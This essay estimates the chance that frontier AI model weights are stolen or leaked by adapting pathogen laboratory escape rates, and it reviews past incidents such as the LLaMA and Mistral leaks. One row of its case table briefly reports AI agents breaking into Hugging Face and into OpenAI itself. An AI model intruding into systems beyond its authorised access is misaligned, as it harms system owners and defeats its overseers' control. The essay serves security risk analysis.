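# Using laboratory escape rates for pathogens to estimate the probability that frontier AI model weights are stolen or leaked

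## What is being carried over, and the arithmetic it needs

A laboratory escape rate is an estimate of how many times per year of operation a dangerous pathogen gets out of a laboratory that handles it. The pathogen may leave in an infected worker or by another route, such as a mechanical failure, and it counts as an escape even if no outbreak follows. Biosafety researchers use these rates when they argue about which experiments are worth the risk.

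Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work, and anyone with a full copy and enough computing power can run the model. Most frontier AI developers (the companies that build the most capable models) keep the weights of their best models private. A weight exfiltration occurs when a complete, usable copy of such weights leaves the developer's control without authorisation, through theft or a leak. There is no settled estimate of how likely this is. One way to estimate it would be to treat an AI developer as a kind of laboratory and apply the escape rate for pathogens.

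In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directs the Meselson Center at the research organisation RAND, explained largely in terms of cost why a thief would want the weights in particular. By the estimates he cited, training GPT-4 had cost $78 million and training Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, whereas running a large language model from its weights usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also avoids the developer's safeguards, because monitoring covers only people who use the model through the developer's own service, and further training can remove the refusals that the developer built in. Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley compared such a theft to the loss of a finished product rather than a blueprint (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over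 Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026).

The usual way to estimate how often something happens is to count past cases, but few thefts of model weights have come to light, as Alper noted in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report of autumn 2026. Laboratories have a longer record. In *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) report more than 50 documented accidental exposures to high-consequence pathogens between 1975 and 2016.

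The longer record of laboratory escapes is useful only if pathogen laboratories and AI developers are alike. They appear alike in two ways: a small number of sites hold something dangerous, and nobody can recall it once it is out. Both similarities need some qualification. The number of sites is small for particular lines of research, but not for high-containment laboratories as a whole. As of 2017, according to Cohen and colleagues, 14 laboratories were working on bird-flu viruses modified to spread through the air among mammals. But 51 laboratories were operating in 2023 at biosafety level 4, the highest of the four standard levels of containment, and laboratories at the level below it, BSL-3, number at least in the thousands worldwide.

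Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control of weights once someone publishes them. No test-and-isolate programme exists for copied files, but colleagues can isolate an infected laboratory worker if they notice in time, and the worker may infect nobody even if they don't. In simulations of a virus resembling early SARS-CoV-2, Cohen and colleagues found that one infected laboratory worker led to an outbreak of 50 or more infections 42% of the time without routine testing, and 20% of the time with weekly testing under optimistic assumptions.

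### Rates, probabilities and exposure units

A *rate* is the number of events counted (the *numerator*) divided by the amount of opportunity those events had to occur (the *denominator*). In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) divided four infections among American laboratory workers by 2,044 years of laboratory operation and got roughly 0.002, or 0.2%, per laboratory per year.

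The *exposure unit* is the unit used in a rate's denominator. Here it is the laboratory-year, which is one laboratory operating for one year, so ten laboratories running for ten years and a hundred laboratories running for one year are both 100 laboratory-years. An analyst could also count people. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that 10,639 workers in the United States had approved access in 2010 to select agents, the pathogens and toxins whose possession the government regulates because they could do serious harm. The choice of unit matters a great deal, because a rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year means one expected event in 500 years at a single laboratory, while 0.2% per worker-year means one every ten years at a laboratory with 50 workers.

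A *probability* is the chance, between 0 and 1, that something happens at least once over a stated amount of exposure. A rate (statisticians call it a hazard rate) is the expected number of events per unit of exposure. It can exceed 1, since a bad enough site could average three events a year. For small values the two are nearly equal, so Klotz and Sylvester can compute 0.2% as a rate and then use it as a probability with little error.

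### The chance of at least one event

Let p be the probability that one site has an event in one year. The probability that the site gets through the year without one is 1 − p. If sites and years do not affect one another, the chance of getting through two site-years is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and every further site-year multiplies in another 1 − p. N sites operating for Y years make N × Y site-years, so:

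chance of no event = (1 − p)^(N × Y)

Either nothing happens or at least one event does. The two chances add up to 1, which gives:

chance of at least one event = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × Y)

Klotz and Sylvester use p = 0.2%, ten sites and ten years for a programme of bird-flu research. The chance of no escapes is 0.998 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 0.82, so the chance of at least one is 18%. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, use the same figures and describe the result as nearly 20%. Multiplying 0.2% by 100 gives the expected number of escapes, 0.2, rather than the probability of at least one. The probability is slightly lower because a decade with two or more escapes counts only once towards it, while every escape counts towards the expected number.

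A second version of the formula starts from the rate. Cut each year into m slices, so short that two events in one slice are practically impossible. If a site can expect r events a year, the chance of an event in one slice is about r/m, and the chance of passing through an exposure of E site-years with no event is (1 − r/m)^(m × E). As the slices get shorter, this expression approaches exp(−r × E), where exp stands for the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. Hence:

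chance of at least one event = 1 − exp(−rate × exposure)

With a rate of 0.002 and an exposure of 100, this again gives 18%. The exponential version is easier to use in what follows because exposure doesn't have to be a whole number of years, and we can add the expected events for sites with different rates inside the brackets.

The formula can also convert a long-run probability into an annual one. A risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security for a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas put the chance of an escape at over 70% across the building's 50-year life. Klotz and Sylvester convert this into 2.4% a year. They then apply that rate to ten laboratories over ten years and get a 91% chance of at least one escape. Simply multiplying 2.4% by 100 laboratory-years would give 240%, which can't be a probability, though it is valid as an expected 2.4 escapes.

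Rounding the annual rate can noticeably change the probability calculated over several years. Cohen and colleagues cite a later estimate by Klotz of 0.003 per laboratory per year, and give a 15.8% chance of release for 14 laboratories over five years. Putting 0.003 into the formula gives 19%. The published 15.8% fits an annual rate of about 0.0025 (own arithmetic), so 0.003 is probably a rounded figure.

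Nevo makes the same kind of calculation for AI, with people in place of laboratories. Suppose a chief executive gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98% confident that each of them won't steal them. The chance that nobody does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little over a third, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. The example shows how risk grows with the number of people who have access. But unlike the laboratory figure, the 2% is an executive's doubt about each colleague and doesn't come from counting thefts. It also has no time period, so converting it to a yearly rate requires a further assumption.

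### What the formula assumes

Analysts can start from the same accident record and reach very different estimates of pandemic risk. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, quotes Daniel Rozell's comparison of two such estimates. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance of causing a pandemic at between 0.01% and 0.1% per laboratory-year, or once in 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years. The virologist Ron Fouchier began with the same data, argued that his own laboratory took special precautions, and arrived at one pandemic every 33 billion years. The estimates differ because of the inputs each used, and the formula itself depends on four assumptions.

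The arithmetic assumes the same probability p for every site, so a developer that lets 50 people read its weights counts the same as one that lets 1,000 people do so. An estimator tests this assumption when choosing the exposure unit.

The formula also treats events as independent, so an escape at one site doesn't change the probability of an escape at another. This assumption may not hold for software. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, intruders corrupted one supplier's updates and, by Nevo's account, placed backdoors in 18,000 organisations. If ten sites each had a 0.2% annual chance of failure and could only fail together, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 0.2% rather than the 2% the formula gives, but any failure would affect all ten. Laboratory risk assessments have had the same problem. When the Department of Homeland Security cut its 50-year estimate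 for the Kansas laboratory from over 70% to 0.11%, the National Research Council's review committee objected to, among other things, how the new estimate handled dependencies. For AI, dependence matters most when estimating from very few developers, since five companies with shared suppliers may provide fewer than five independent observations.

The third assumption is that the rate is constant. The formula can still be used if the rate varies, provided that p is the average over the period in question, but an average from past years may not hold for future ones. The adjustment for a changing threat accounts for this.

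Finally, the formula assumes the numerator includes every event. If only half of all events become known, the true rate is twice the measured one, and an 18% chance becomes 33% (own arithmetic). Undercounting is plausible, since the SolarWinds intruders had roughly 14 months of undetected access, according to Nevo. Counting AI incidents therefore also means considering the detection probability, the chance that an actual event is noticed and becomes publicly known.

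### An illustrative case and the steps of the estimate

A single example will show how each choice changes the answer. In it, five developers, each with 1,000 access holders, are observed for four years. An access holder is a person whose permissions allow them to read or copy the weights or, on the biological side, to enter a laboratory that holds the pathogen.

The five developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which Representative Ro Khanna asked in autumn 2026 for data on attempts to reach their weights, as Alper reported. The figure of 1,000 is an assumption. Nevo said in 2024 that hundreds of people had access even at the companies he thought most careful, and Senators Banks and Grassley were still asking in April 2026 how many people held privileged access, which suggests that the figures were not public. The four-year period was chosen for convenience, as was the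 assumption that the same five companies were at the frontier throughout. Banks and Grassley wrote to nine companies, and using their list would give 36 developer-years instead of 20.

Carrying the 0.2% over untouched, with a developer-year standing in for a laboratory-year, gives 1 − 0.998^20, or a 3.9% chance of at least one weight exfiltration among the five developers in four years. With the 2.4% from the Kansas assessment the answer is 38%. Both results are own arithmetic, and no published estimate appears to make the full transfer. They are starting points, and neither deserves belief until the estimator has gone through the following steps:

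1. Establish what the laboratory rate counts, in its numerator and in its denominator.
2. Define the AI event just as narrowly, and count the known cases that meet the definition.
3. Decide whether laboratories and AI developers belong in one reference class, that is, the set of past cases from which one takes a frequency to estimate a new case.
4. Choose the exposure unit. The illustrative case contains 20 developer-years, but it also contains 20,000 access-holder-years, and a rate per person would lead to a different answer from a rate per company.
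5. Combine the laboratory rate with the short record of the developers themselves, using a borrowing weight, a number from 0 to 1 that says how much the laboratory evidence counts.
6. Adjust the combined rate for attackers and defences that change over time.
7. Turn the rate into a probability with the formula above, check it against other evidence, and report it as a range with its assumptions attached.

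## What the laboratory rates count

The figure of 0.2% per laboratory-year is based on four infected workers. Their cases come from a 2012 review in which Henkel, Miller and Weyant of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) examined the thefts, losses and releases of select agents that American laboratories reported between 2004 and 2010. According to CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013), this was the first such review since Congress passed new laws in 2002, after the 2001 anthrax attacks. It found 11 laboratory-acquired infections: six with the bacterium *Brucella*, four with *Francisella tularensis*, which causes tularaemia, and one with the soil fungus *Coccidioides*. Nobody died, and no infected worker passed the disease on.

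Fouchier notes in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that four of the 11 infections happened in BSL-3 laboratories. An average of 292 laboratories a year held select agents over seven years, which gives the denominator of 2,044 laboratory-years.

These are infections, which Klotz and Sylvester count as escapes by inferring that a worker with an undetected infection carries it out of the building. They describe the four infections as undetected or unreported, presumably meaning at the time, since CDC did hear of them. The absence of onward spread is only limited reassurance, because none of the three organisms passes easily between people, whereas an influenza virus can.

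### Why 0.2% is a lower bound

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) gives the infection rate as "at least" 0.2% per laboratory-year because the numerator includes only infections at BSL-3, while the denominator includes every registered site from BSL-2 to BSL-4. Excluding the BSL-2 and BSL-4 sites would raise the rate, since the same four infections would be divided by fewer laboratory-years. CDC had not published the number of sites by biosafety level, and Klotz and Sylvester asked for it without success.

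More recent figures suggest that the correction is small. At the end of 2024, 181 of the 230 organisations registered with the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates this work, could work at BSL-3. If the share was the same in 2004–2010, the four infections occurred over about 1,600 laboratory-years, a rate of 0.25% per laboratory per year (own arithmetic). Klotz's later estimate for 14 laboratories is based on roughly the same annual rate.

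The 0.2% is a rate per organisation, because the 292 were what the programme calls entities, such as universities, companies and state health departments. One entity may run several laboratories, and if some of the 292 did, the rate per laboratory is lower. This matters less here than it would in assessing a single laboratory, because an AI developer is also an organisation.

Chance matters more than either adjustment. A true average of about one to ten infections could plausibly have produced the four that CDC recorded, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.05% to 0.5% per laboratory-year (own arithmetic, treating the infections as independent). The count may also be incomplete. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* reports that routine blood tests have identified laboratory workers who had been infected without any known accident. Those infections were probably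 too mild to notice, but they would still belong in the numerator.

### Counting people and hours

The same infections can also be expressed as a rate per person. About 10,000 people a year had approval to work with select agents, or 70,000 person-years over the seven years, so four infections give a rate of 0.0057% per person-year. CIDRAP News gives 1.6 infections per 10,000 authorised workers, or 0.016%, because that rate includes all 11 infections. CDC's authors considered that rate low compared with other scientific research and development facilities, where government statistics showed 15.9 to 22.3 occupational illnesses per 10,000 workers in 2006–2009.

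Lipsitch and Inglesby also used a record from the laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), where workers had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003. At 2,000 hours to a full-time year, that is 317 worker-years, so the rate is about 1% per worker-year.

The NIAID rate is around 165 times the rate per approved person (own arithmetic). Part of the gap comes from what counts as a person, since someone approved to enter a laboratory may rarely go in. But the difference in hours can't easily explain the whole gap, because the average approved person would then have spent only about 12 hours a year in a BSL-3 laboratory. The NIAID record also starts two decades earlier, covers a single institute and contains just three infections. NIAID may also have been better at finding infections. The choice of exposure unit depends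 on whether an AI developer's access holders are more like approved people or full-time laboratory workers, and it can change the estimate by a factor of more than a hundred.

### The dispute over one laboratory in Rotterdam

An exchange in the microbiology journal *mBio* was mainly about whether an average rate is a good guide to the risk at a particular laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied the 0.2% by the chance that an infected worker would start a global spread of influenza, which they put at between 5% and 60%. This gave their pandemic risk of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. They called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be too high, including that most of this research takes place in enhanced BSL-3 laboratories and that vaccines and antiviral drugs could protect the workers.

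Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam did this kind of research, studying how bird flu spreads between ferrets. He objected that the historical figures did not account for the pathogen or the precautions. He recalculated the risk for his own laboratory, starting from the four infections in 70,000 person-years and reducing the rate in four steps.

| Fouchier's reasoning | Multiply by | Infections per person-year |
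|---|---|---|
| Four infections at BSL-3 in 70,000 person-years | – | 5.7 in 100,000 |
| No infection involved a virus, so the rate is below 1 in 70,000 | 0.25 | under 1.4 in 100,000 |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training, work in pairs | 0.1 | under 1.4 in 1 million |
| Vaccination, about 65% effective | 0.35 | under 5 in 10 million |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure, about 80% effective | 0.2 | under 1 in 10 million |

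The evidence behind these steps varies. The vaccine and drug factors come from published studies of influenza. Fouchier assumed that the containment factor was at least ten. He described the precautions in detail (staff handle the virus through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets, and air flows inwards if a cabinet leaks), but wrote that the size of their benefit was unknown.

Ten people had access to the laboratory, so he expected less than one infection in a million years. He then divided the chance that an infected worker would infect others by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers should shed less virus, by another 100 because the hospital would quarantine them, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets. The result was less than one case of onward transmission in 33 billion years. In total he had divided the historical risk by about 11 million, including three round factors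 of 10, 100 and 100 that multiply to 100,000 (own arithmetic).

Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), objected that the first step used the wrong denominator. Fouchier had excluded bacterial infections from the numerator but kept the years of bacterial work in the denominator. He had also set an upper limit on risk using the total for all safety levels, which is too large a denominator and so can only give a lower limit. Fouchier had acknowledged that this total understates the rate at BSL-3. Moreover, finding no viral infections in N laboratory-years does not show that the rate is below 1 in N; the usual 95% upper limit is 3 in N. Viral infections had in any case occurred in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom.

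They called the factor of ten arbitrary and criticised the factor of 100 for quarantine in similar terms. Fouchier also used a factor of 100 for the reduced shedding of virus. They read the clinical studies as supporting a factor of 5 to 8, and only if someone noticed the infection in time and the drugs worked against the altered virus.

They also accused Fouchier of counting some protections twice. Many of the workers in the historical record had received vaccines, or prompt treatment after a suspected exposure. The 0.2% is therefore largely a rate of infection despite those measures, and multiplying it by 0.35 and then by 0.2 counts them again. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If a base rate comes from organisations that had access controls and monitoring, a developer can justify lowering it only by showing that its own are better.

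The last objection concerned accidents that bypass the precautions. In three incidents that CDC had recently disclosed, staff mistakenly believed material was harmless and sent it out of a BSL-3 laboratory. The materials were anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and a flu sample contaminated with a dangerous bird-flu strain. The BSL-3 laboratory's cabinets and training could not protect people at the receiving laboratory, who didn't know what they were handling. A comparable accident at an AI developer would be a copy of the weights left on a system that nobody was guarding because nobody knew the copy was there.

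Fouchier is probably right that a laboratory with sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff is safer than the average of 292 laboratories. But the figure of 33 billion years depends on multiplying the factors together, which is valid only if each precaution still works when the others have failed. A mislabelled sample defeats the cabinets, the vaccination and the quarantine at once. Once the risk from such accidents exceeds one in a million years, further precautions inside the laboratory barely affect the total risk.

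Fouchier's estimate also covers one laboratory with ten people, whereas Klotz and Sylvester wanted to know the risk from everyone doing such research. Their 18% for ten laboratories over ten years is almost 100 times the risk for one laboratory in one year. In their worst case, which uses the 2.4% a year from Kansas, they multiply the 91% chance of an escape by a 30% chance that the infected worker seeds a pandemic, and get 27%. (Their range for that second chance runs from 1% to 30%.)

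Both sides could be right about the laboratories they describe. Suppose nine laboratories were as safe as Fouchier believed his to be, and a tenth had the ordinary rate of 0.2% a year. The chance of at least one infection in ten years would be about 2%, nearly all of it from the tenth laboratory (own arithmetic). Evidence that one developer has excellent security is therefore a poor basis for estimating the chance that weights are exfiltrated from at least one of five developers.

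### Two official estimates for one building

The Department of Homeland Security first estimated the chance of a pathogen escaping from the planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas at over 70% in 50 years, and later at 0.11%. These estimates come to 2.4% and 0.0022% a year, so the first is about 1,100 times the second (own arithmetic). In the illustrative case, using the second rate instead of the first lowers the chance of at least one event from 38% to 0.04%.

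The 70% also measures a different event from the 0.2%. The National Research Council, which reviewed both assessments, described the 70% as the chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection, at a cost of $9–50 billion. That is an outbreak among livestock, a later and more serious stage than the infection of a laboratory worker. Yet the first Kansas rate is 12 times the rate for infected workers, so the two rates can't simply be the ends of one range.

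The council thought that even the first estimate might well be too low. In a passage that Klotz and Sylvester quote, it wrote that the second estimate relied on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates". It also said that the department had underestimated how much infectious material could escape and had mishandled uncertainties and dependencies. Klotz and Sylvester trust the council because it had nothing to gain from the answer.

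Better design or procedures may explain part of the fall between the two assessments. But the council's complaint about human error matches Lipsitch and Inglesby's criticism of Fouchier's factors. Both very low probabilities were calculated from component estimates, and the weakest of these were for how often people make mistakes. An AI developer could estimate its own risk in the same way, by listing every route to the weights and multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails. Judging by the Kansas figures, the answer could depend heavily on who chooses those chances.

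### The record since 2010

CDC received 16 reports of thefts, losses and releases in 2004 and 269 in 2010. According to CIDRAP News, the review said the increase probably reflected outreach to laboratories and new guidance in 2008. Of the 727 reports over the whole period, *Pathogen Security* counts 639 as releases and 88 as losses. A release need not be an escape. The Federal Select Agent Program uses the word for any event in which a worker is exposed or a pathogen gets past primary containment. Its examples include needlesticks, animal bites and spills outside a safety cabinet.

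For 2023, the Federal Select Agent Program reported 215 releases. One worker fell ill and infected nobody else. The programme had 226 registered organisations that year, and 8,599 people had current approval. In 2024 there were 273 release reports and no illnesses, with 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved people. The 2024 report, published in September 2025, was still the latest listed in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* in July 2026.

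If the worker who fell ill in 2023 belonged to a registered organisation, the two years together give one illness in 456 organisation-years, or 0.22%. This is close to the old rate of 0.2%, but it is only weak evidence for that rate. At the old rate, the most likely result for two years was no illness, and two illnesses would not have been surprising (own arithmetic).

Only 83 of the 273 releases were reported by registered organisations, so it would be wrong to divide the full total by the 230 organisations on the register. The other 190 reports came from outside the register, mainly from diagnostic laboratories that come across a select agent while testing patients' samples. Of the 945 people who received health checks or treatment after a release, 876 were exposed at such laboratories. Most of the people exposed were therefore working at sites that the denominator leaves out, where nobody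 expected the pathogen to be.

Changes in reporting can raise or lower these rates substantially without any change in safety. At the US Army's infectious-disease institute, the rate of incidents per entry into BSL-4 laboratories rose nearly fivefold, from 0.054% in 2010 to 0.261% in 2011. CIDRAP News attributes the increase to the institute starting to record pinholes and small tears in the outer layer of gloves. No illnesses occurred in either year.

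A lack of reports can mislead in the opposite direction. *Entities’ Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examined reporting at CDC's request. The concern was that organisations that report nothing for years may be under-reporting, and may pose more risk than those that report regularly. The same concern applies to an AI developer that has disclosed no security incidents.

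Canada collects reports on a wider range of pathogens. Its licensed facilities must report any incident that caused or could have caused an infection, according to *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022*. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposure incidents in 2024, involving 132 people. One incident led to a confirmed infection and two to suspected infections. There were 1,052 active licences, so the rate was 67.5 incidents per 1,000 licences, compared with 61.5 in 2023 and an average of 55.5 over 2016–2023. The difference from the average was not statistically significant.

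Most of this work involves less dangerous organisms than those on the select agent list. About 93% of the licences were for the second of Canada's four risk groups, and the one confirmed infection was with *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common bacterium. The rates also vary widely by type of employer. From 2016 to 2023, government public health laboratories averaged 165 incidents per 1,000 licences a year, and private companies averaged 11.5. The companies may do safer work or report fewer of their incidents. An analyst who chose private companies as the closest match to AI developers would start from about one-fourteenth of the public health laboratories' rate, without knowing which explanation was right.

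### Exposure, infection and spread

The American and Canadian records together show that the numbers fall sharply from one stage of an accident to the next. I calculated the rates below from the counts above. A site is a registered organisation in the United States and a licence in Canada.

| Event | Count | Site-years | Rate per 1,000 site-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at a registered organisation, US, 2024 | 83 | 230 | 361 |
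| Confirmed exposure incident, Canada, 2024 | 71 | 1,052 | 67 |
| Confirmed or suspected infection, Canada, 2024 | 3 | 1,052 | 2.9 |
| Infection at BSL-3, US, 2004–2010 | 4 | 2,044 | 2.0 |
| Infection of another person by a worker, US, 2004–2010 | 0 | 2,044 | none recorded |

The pathogens and reporting rules differ from row to row, so the table supports only rough comparisons. But both countries had more than ten times as many exposures as infections. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* counted 361 exposure incidents between 2016 and 2022, involving 781 people, of whom 25 had a confirmed or suspected infection. The United States had 639 releases and 11 infections in 2004–2010, and 488 releases and one infection in 2023 and 2024.

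Joseph Kanabrocki, a biosafety specialist at the University of Chicago, told CIDRAP News that he would like workers' exposures to be reported separately from thefts and losses. He said exposures are bound to happen occasionally and don't amount to an uncontrolled release. He was discussing laboratory reporting, but the distinction also matters when applying a rate to AI. In the illustrative case, the American release rate gives a 99.9% chance of at least one event in 20 developer-years, and the Canadian exposure rate gives 74%. The Canadian infection rate gives 5.5%, and the American infection rate gives the 3.9% already calculated. An analyst could accurately call any of these the rate of laboratory accidents. Exposure rates are the wrong ones to use for weight exfiltration, because they mostly count accidents with no further consequence, whereas exfiltration means that a complete copy has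 already left the developer's control.

Spread beyond the laboratory is even rarer. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, work in the laboratories it regulates has caused no reported illness in the general public since the programme began in 2003. That covers roughly 5,000 organisation-years (own calculation from the size of the register). The worldwide record is worse. Klotz and Sylvester list smallpox escapes in Britain, SARS outbreaks after the main epidemic had ended, the British foot-and-mouth outbreak of 2007 and the influenza pandemic of 1977. Fouchier disputes the 1977 case, arguing that nobody knows what happened and that influenza research then had too little containment for the case to count against a modern BSL-3 laboratory. Because these events are so rare, including or excluding a single case can change the rate considerably.

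### Thefts

These records contain almost no reports of theft. American laboratories reported no thefts of select agents between 2004 and 2010, and none in 2023 or 2024, a total of about 2,500 organisation-years. Canada's system received one report of a stolen pathogen between 2018 and 2022. A student had threatened to steal one, but officials followed up and found that no theft had taken place.

Reported losses usually turn out to be record-keeping errors. All eight reported in the United States in 2023 were such errors. Of the nine in 2024, the laboratory recovered one and the other eight were record-keeping errors, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2025). The 88 loss reports from 2004–2010 included one confirmed loss, a fungus sample that disappeared during one of 3,412 transfers. The FBI concluded that a commercial shipping facility had destroyed it. The Federal Select Agent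 Program also passes security concerns to the FBI, and in 2024 these included a trespasser who never reached the registered area and a suspected phishing email.

Thefts may have occurred even where none were reported, because a worker could take a sample too small for any inventory to show as missing and grow more of it elsewhere. Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that scientists have used pathogens from their own laboratories to cause harm. They wanted a separate calculation for deliberate theft, by insiders or outsiders, because the accident figures don't include it. Applying the 0.2% rate of accidental infection to the theft of model weights assumes that thieves succeed about as often as laboratory workers are accidentally infected, and nothing in the laboratory record supports that assumption.

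## Defining the AI event and counting what has happened

Security incidents at AI developers range from stolen passwords to stolen models, much as laboratory accidents range from needlesticks to outbreaks. Counting everything that newspapers call a breach will give a far higher rate than counting only stolen or leaked weights. Weight exfiltration is a narrow category because a complete and usable copy of the weights has to leave the developer.

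Proposed and existing rules define the event differently. In a framework for regulating advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) lists "unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights" as a critical safety incident, alongside malicious changes to the weights. That wording could also cover a partial copy. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, counts unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The theft of a developer's best model would not meet that part of the definition if nobody was hurt.

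Partial copies don't count here because a model missing a large part of its weights doesn't work without expensive retraining. In this respect weights are safer than pathogens, since a thief needs nearly all of a model's weights but only a trace of a pathogen.

### Stages of a weight loss

An outside attacker first breaks into the developer's systems, perhaps through an employee's laptop or messaging account. The weights are normally stored elsewhere, so the attacker must then reach the storage that holds them or the servers that run the model. An employee with permission to read the weights can skip both steps. The attacker or employee must then move the whole copy to a machine that the developer doesn't control. The transfer can be large. A model with 65 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 130 gigabytes (own arithmetic), and recent models are probably much bigger.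 Finally, whoever receives the copy must be able to decrypt it and have the chips and software to run it.

These stages roughly match those of a laboratory accident.

| Weight loss | Laboratory counterpart | How a weight loss can stop there | How a laboratory accident can stop there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into the developer's systems | Exposure | The intruder never finds the weights | The worker doesn't become infected |
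| Reach to the stored weights | Infection | The developer cuts the intruder off before the copy is complete | The worker recovers and infects nobody |
| A full copy leaving | Escape | The copy is encrypted or damaged | The pathogen dies out or colleagues isolate the worker |
| A usable copy in someone else's hands | Spread | No known way to recall it | Quarantine or immunity ends the outbreak |

The analogy is weakest at infection, the stage that the 0.2% rate measures. Most infections spread no further, but the loss of the weights is complete as soon as someone else has one full copy.

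An analyst who follows the table strictly would read 0.2% as the yearly rate at which someone reaches the stored weights without permission, and would then need the chance that a full copy leaves. If that chance were one in four, the probability of at least one exfiltration in the illustrative case would fall from 3.9% to 1.0%. Another analyst might compare a loss of model weights with spread beyond the laboratory, because both are the outcome people fear. American laboratories have reported no such spread in roughly 5,000 organisation-years, so the 95% upper limit is 3 in 5,000, or 0.06% a year, which gives at most 1.2% over 20 developer-years (all own arithmetic).

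Neither correction is clearly better than the uncorrected 0.2%. The one-in-four figure is invented, and the absence of spread is largely due to biology, whereas a copied file doesn't need to be contagious. The best reason for starting from the infection rate is that with both an infected worker and a stolen copy, something dangerous has got past the barriers.

Lipsitch and Inglesby then multiplied the infection rate by the probability of global spread. An estimate of weight loss shouldn't include such a factor, because the loss is complete once someone else has a copy. Whether the holder then does any harm is a separate question, and the developer has little influence over it. Anthropic could ban accounts that misused its Claude models, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports, but someone who holds the weights doesn't need an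 account.

### The public record, case by case

For counting events, the four years in the illustrative case run from November 2022 to November 2026. This period covers every case below except the first months of one employee's copying at Google. The five developers are the same as before.

| Case | Furthest stage publicly known | One of the five? | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA weights spread online, March 2023 | Usable copies in other hands | Yes | Disputable |
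| A Mistral model appears online, January 2024 | Usable copies in other hands | No | No |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's internal forum, early 2023 | Intrusion | Yes | No |
| Red teamers in Anthropic's Slack, October 2026 | Intrusion | Yes | No |
| Linwei Ding copies Google's files, 2022–2023 | Documents left, no weights | Yes | No |
| Distillation campaigns, 2026 | None, as the copying was of behaviour | Yes | No |
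| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Intrusion, including into OpenAI itself | Yes | No |
| Breaches at Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Reach to some customers' models | No | No |
| An anonymous upload called numbat, 2026 | Unverified claim of a copy | Yes, if genuine | Not as it stands |

### LLaMA and Mistral

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in February 2023. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files from other users' computers. Meta sent takedown requests, but people kept sharing copies.

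The Meta case fits most of the definition, because the weights were not public and the copies were complete and ran. It is doubtful whether the weights left Meta's control without authorisation, because Meta itself had sent copies to outsiders. The unauthorised step came afterwards, apparently when a recipient passed the files on or someone obtained them through a recipient.

In laboratory records, an infection is counted against the laboratory where it happened, even if another laboratory sent the sample. By that convention, the LLaMA leak belongs to an unknown recipient, and Meta's count stays at zero. But the recipients of LLaMA aren't in the denominator, so assigning the leak to them drops it from the estimate. A developer that gives its weights to hundreds of outsiders has also chosen a risky way to store them. Because the question is about developers losing control of weights, it makes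 more sense to count the leak against Meta.

Whether LLaMA was a frontier model is harder to settle. Meta's researchers reported that the largest version, with 65 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), was competitive with PaLM-540B, a much larger Google model and one of the strongest described in print by then. But OpenAI released GPT-4, which was far more capable, eleven days after the link appeared. There is still no fixed test for what counts as a frontier model. Anthropic's framework suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense than one based on training costs alone. In July 2023, Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor for anyone to download, which suggests that it didn't regard models of this class as secrets worth guarding closely.

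The other leak of complete weights involved Mistral, a French developer. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's private models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described the file as a *quantised* version of an old model, meaning its weights had been stored at lower precision to save space.

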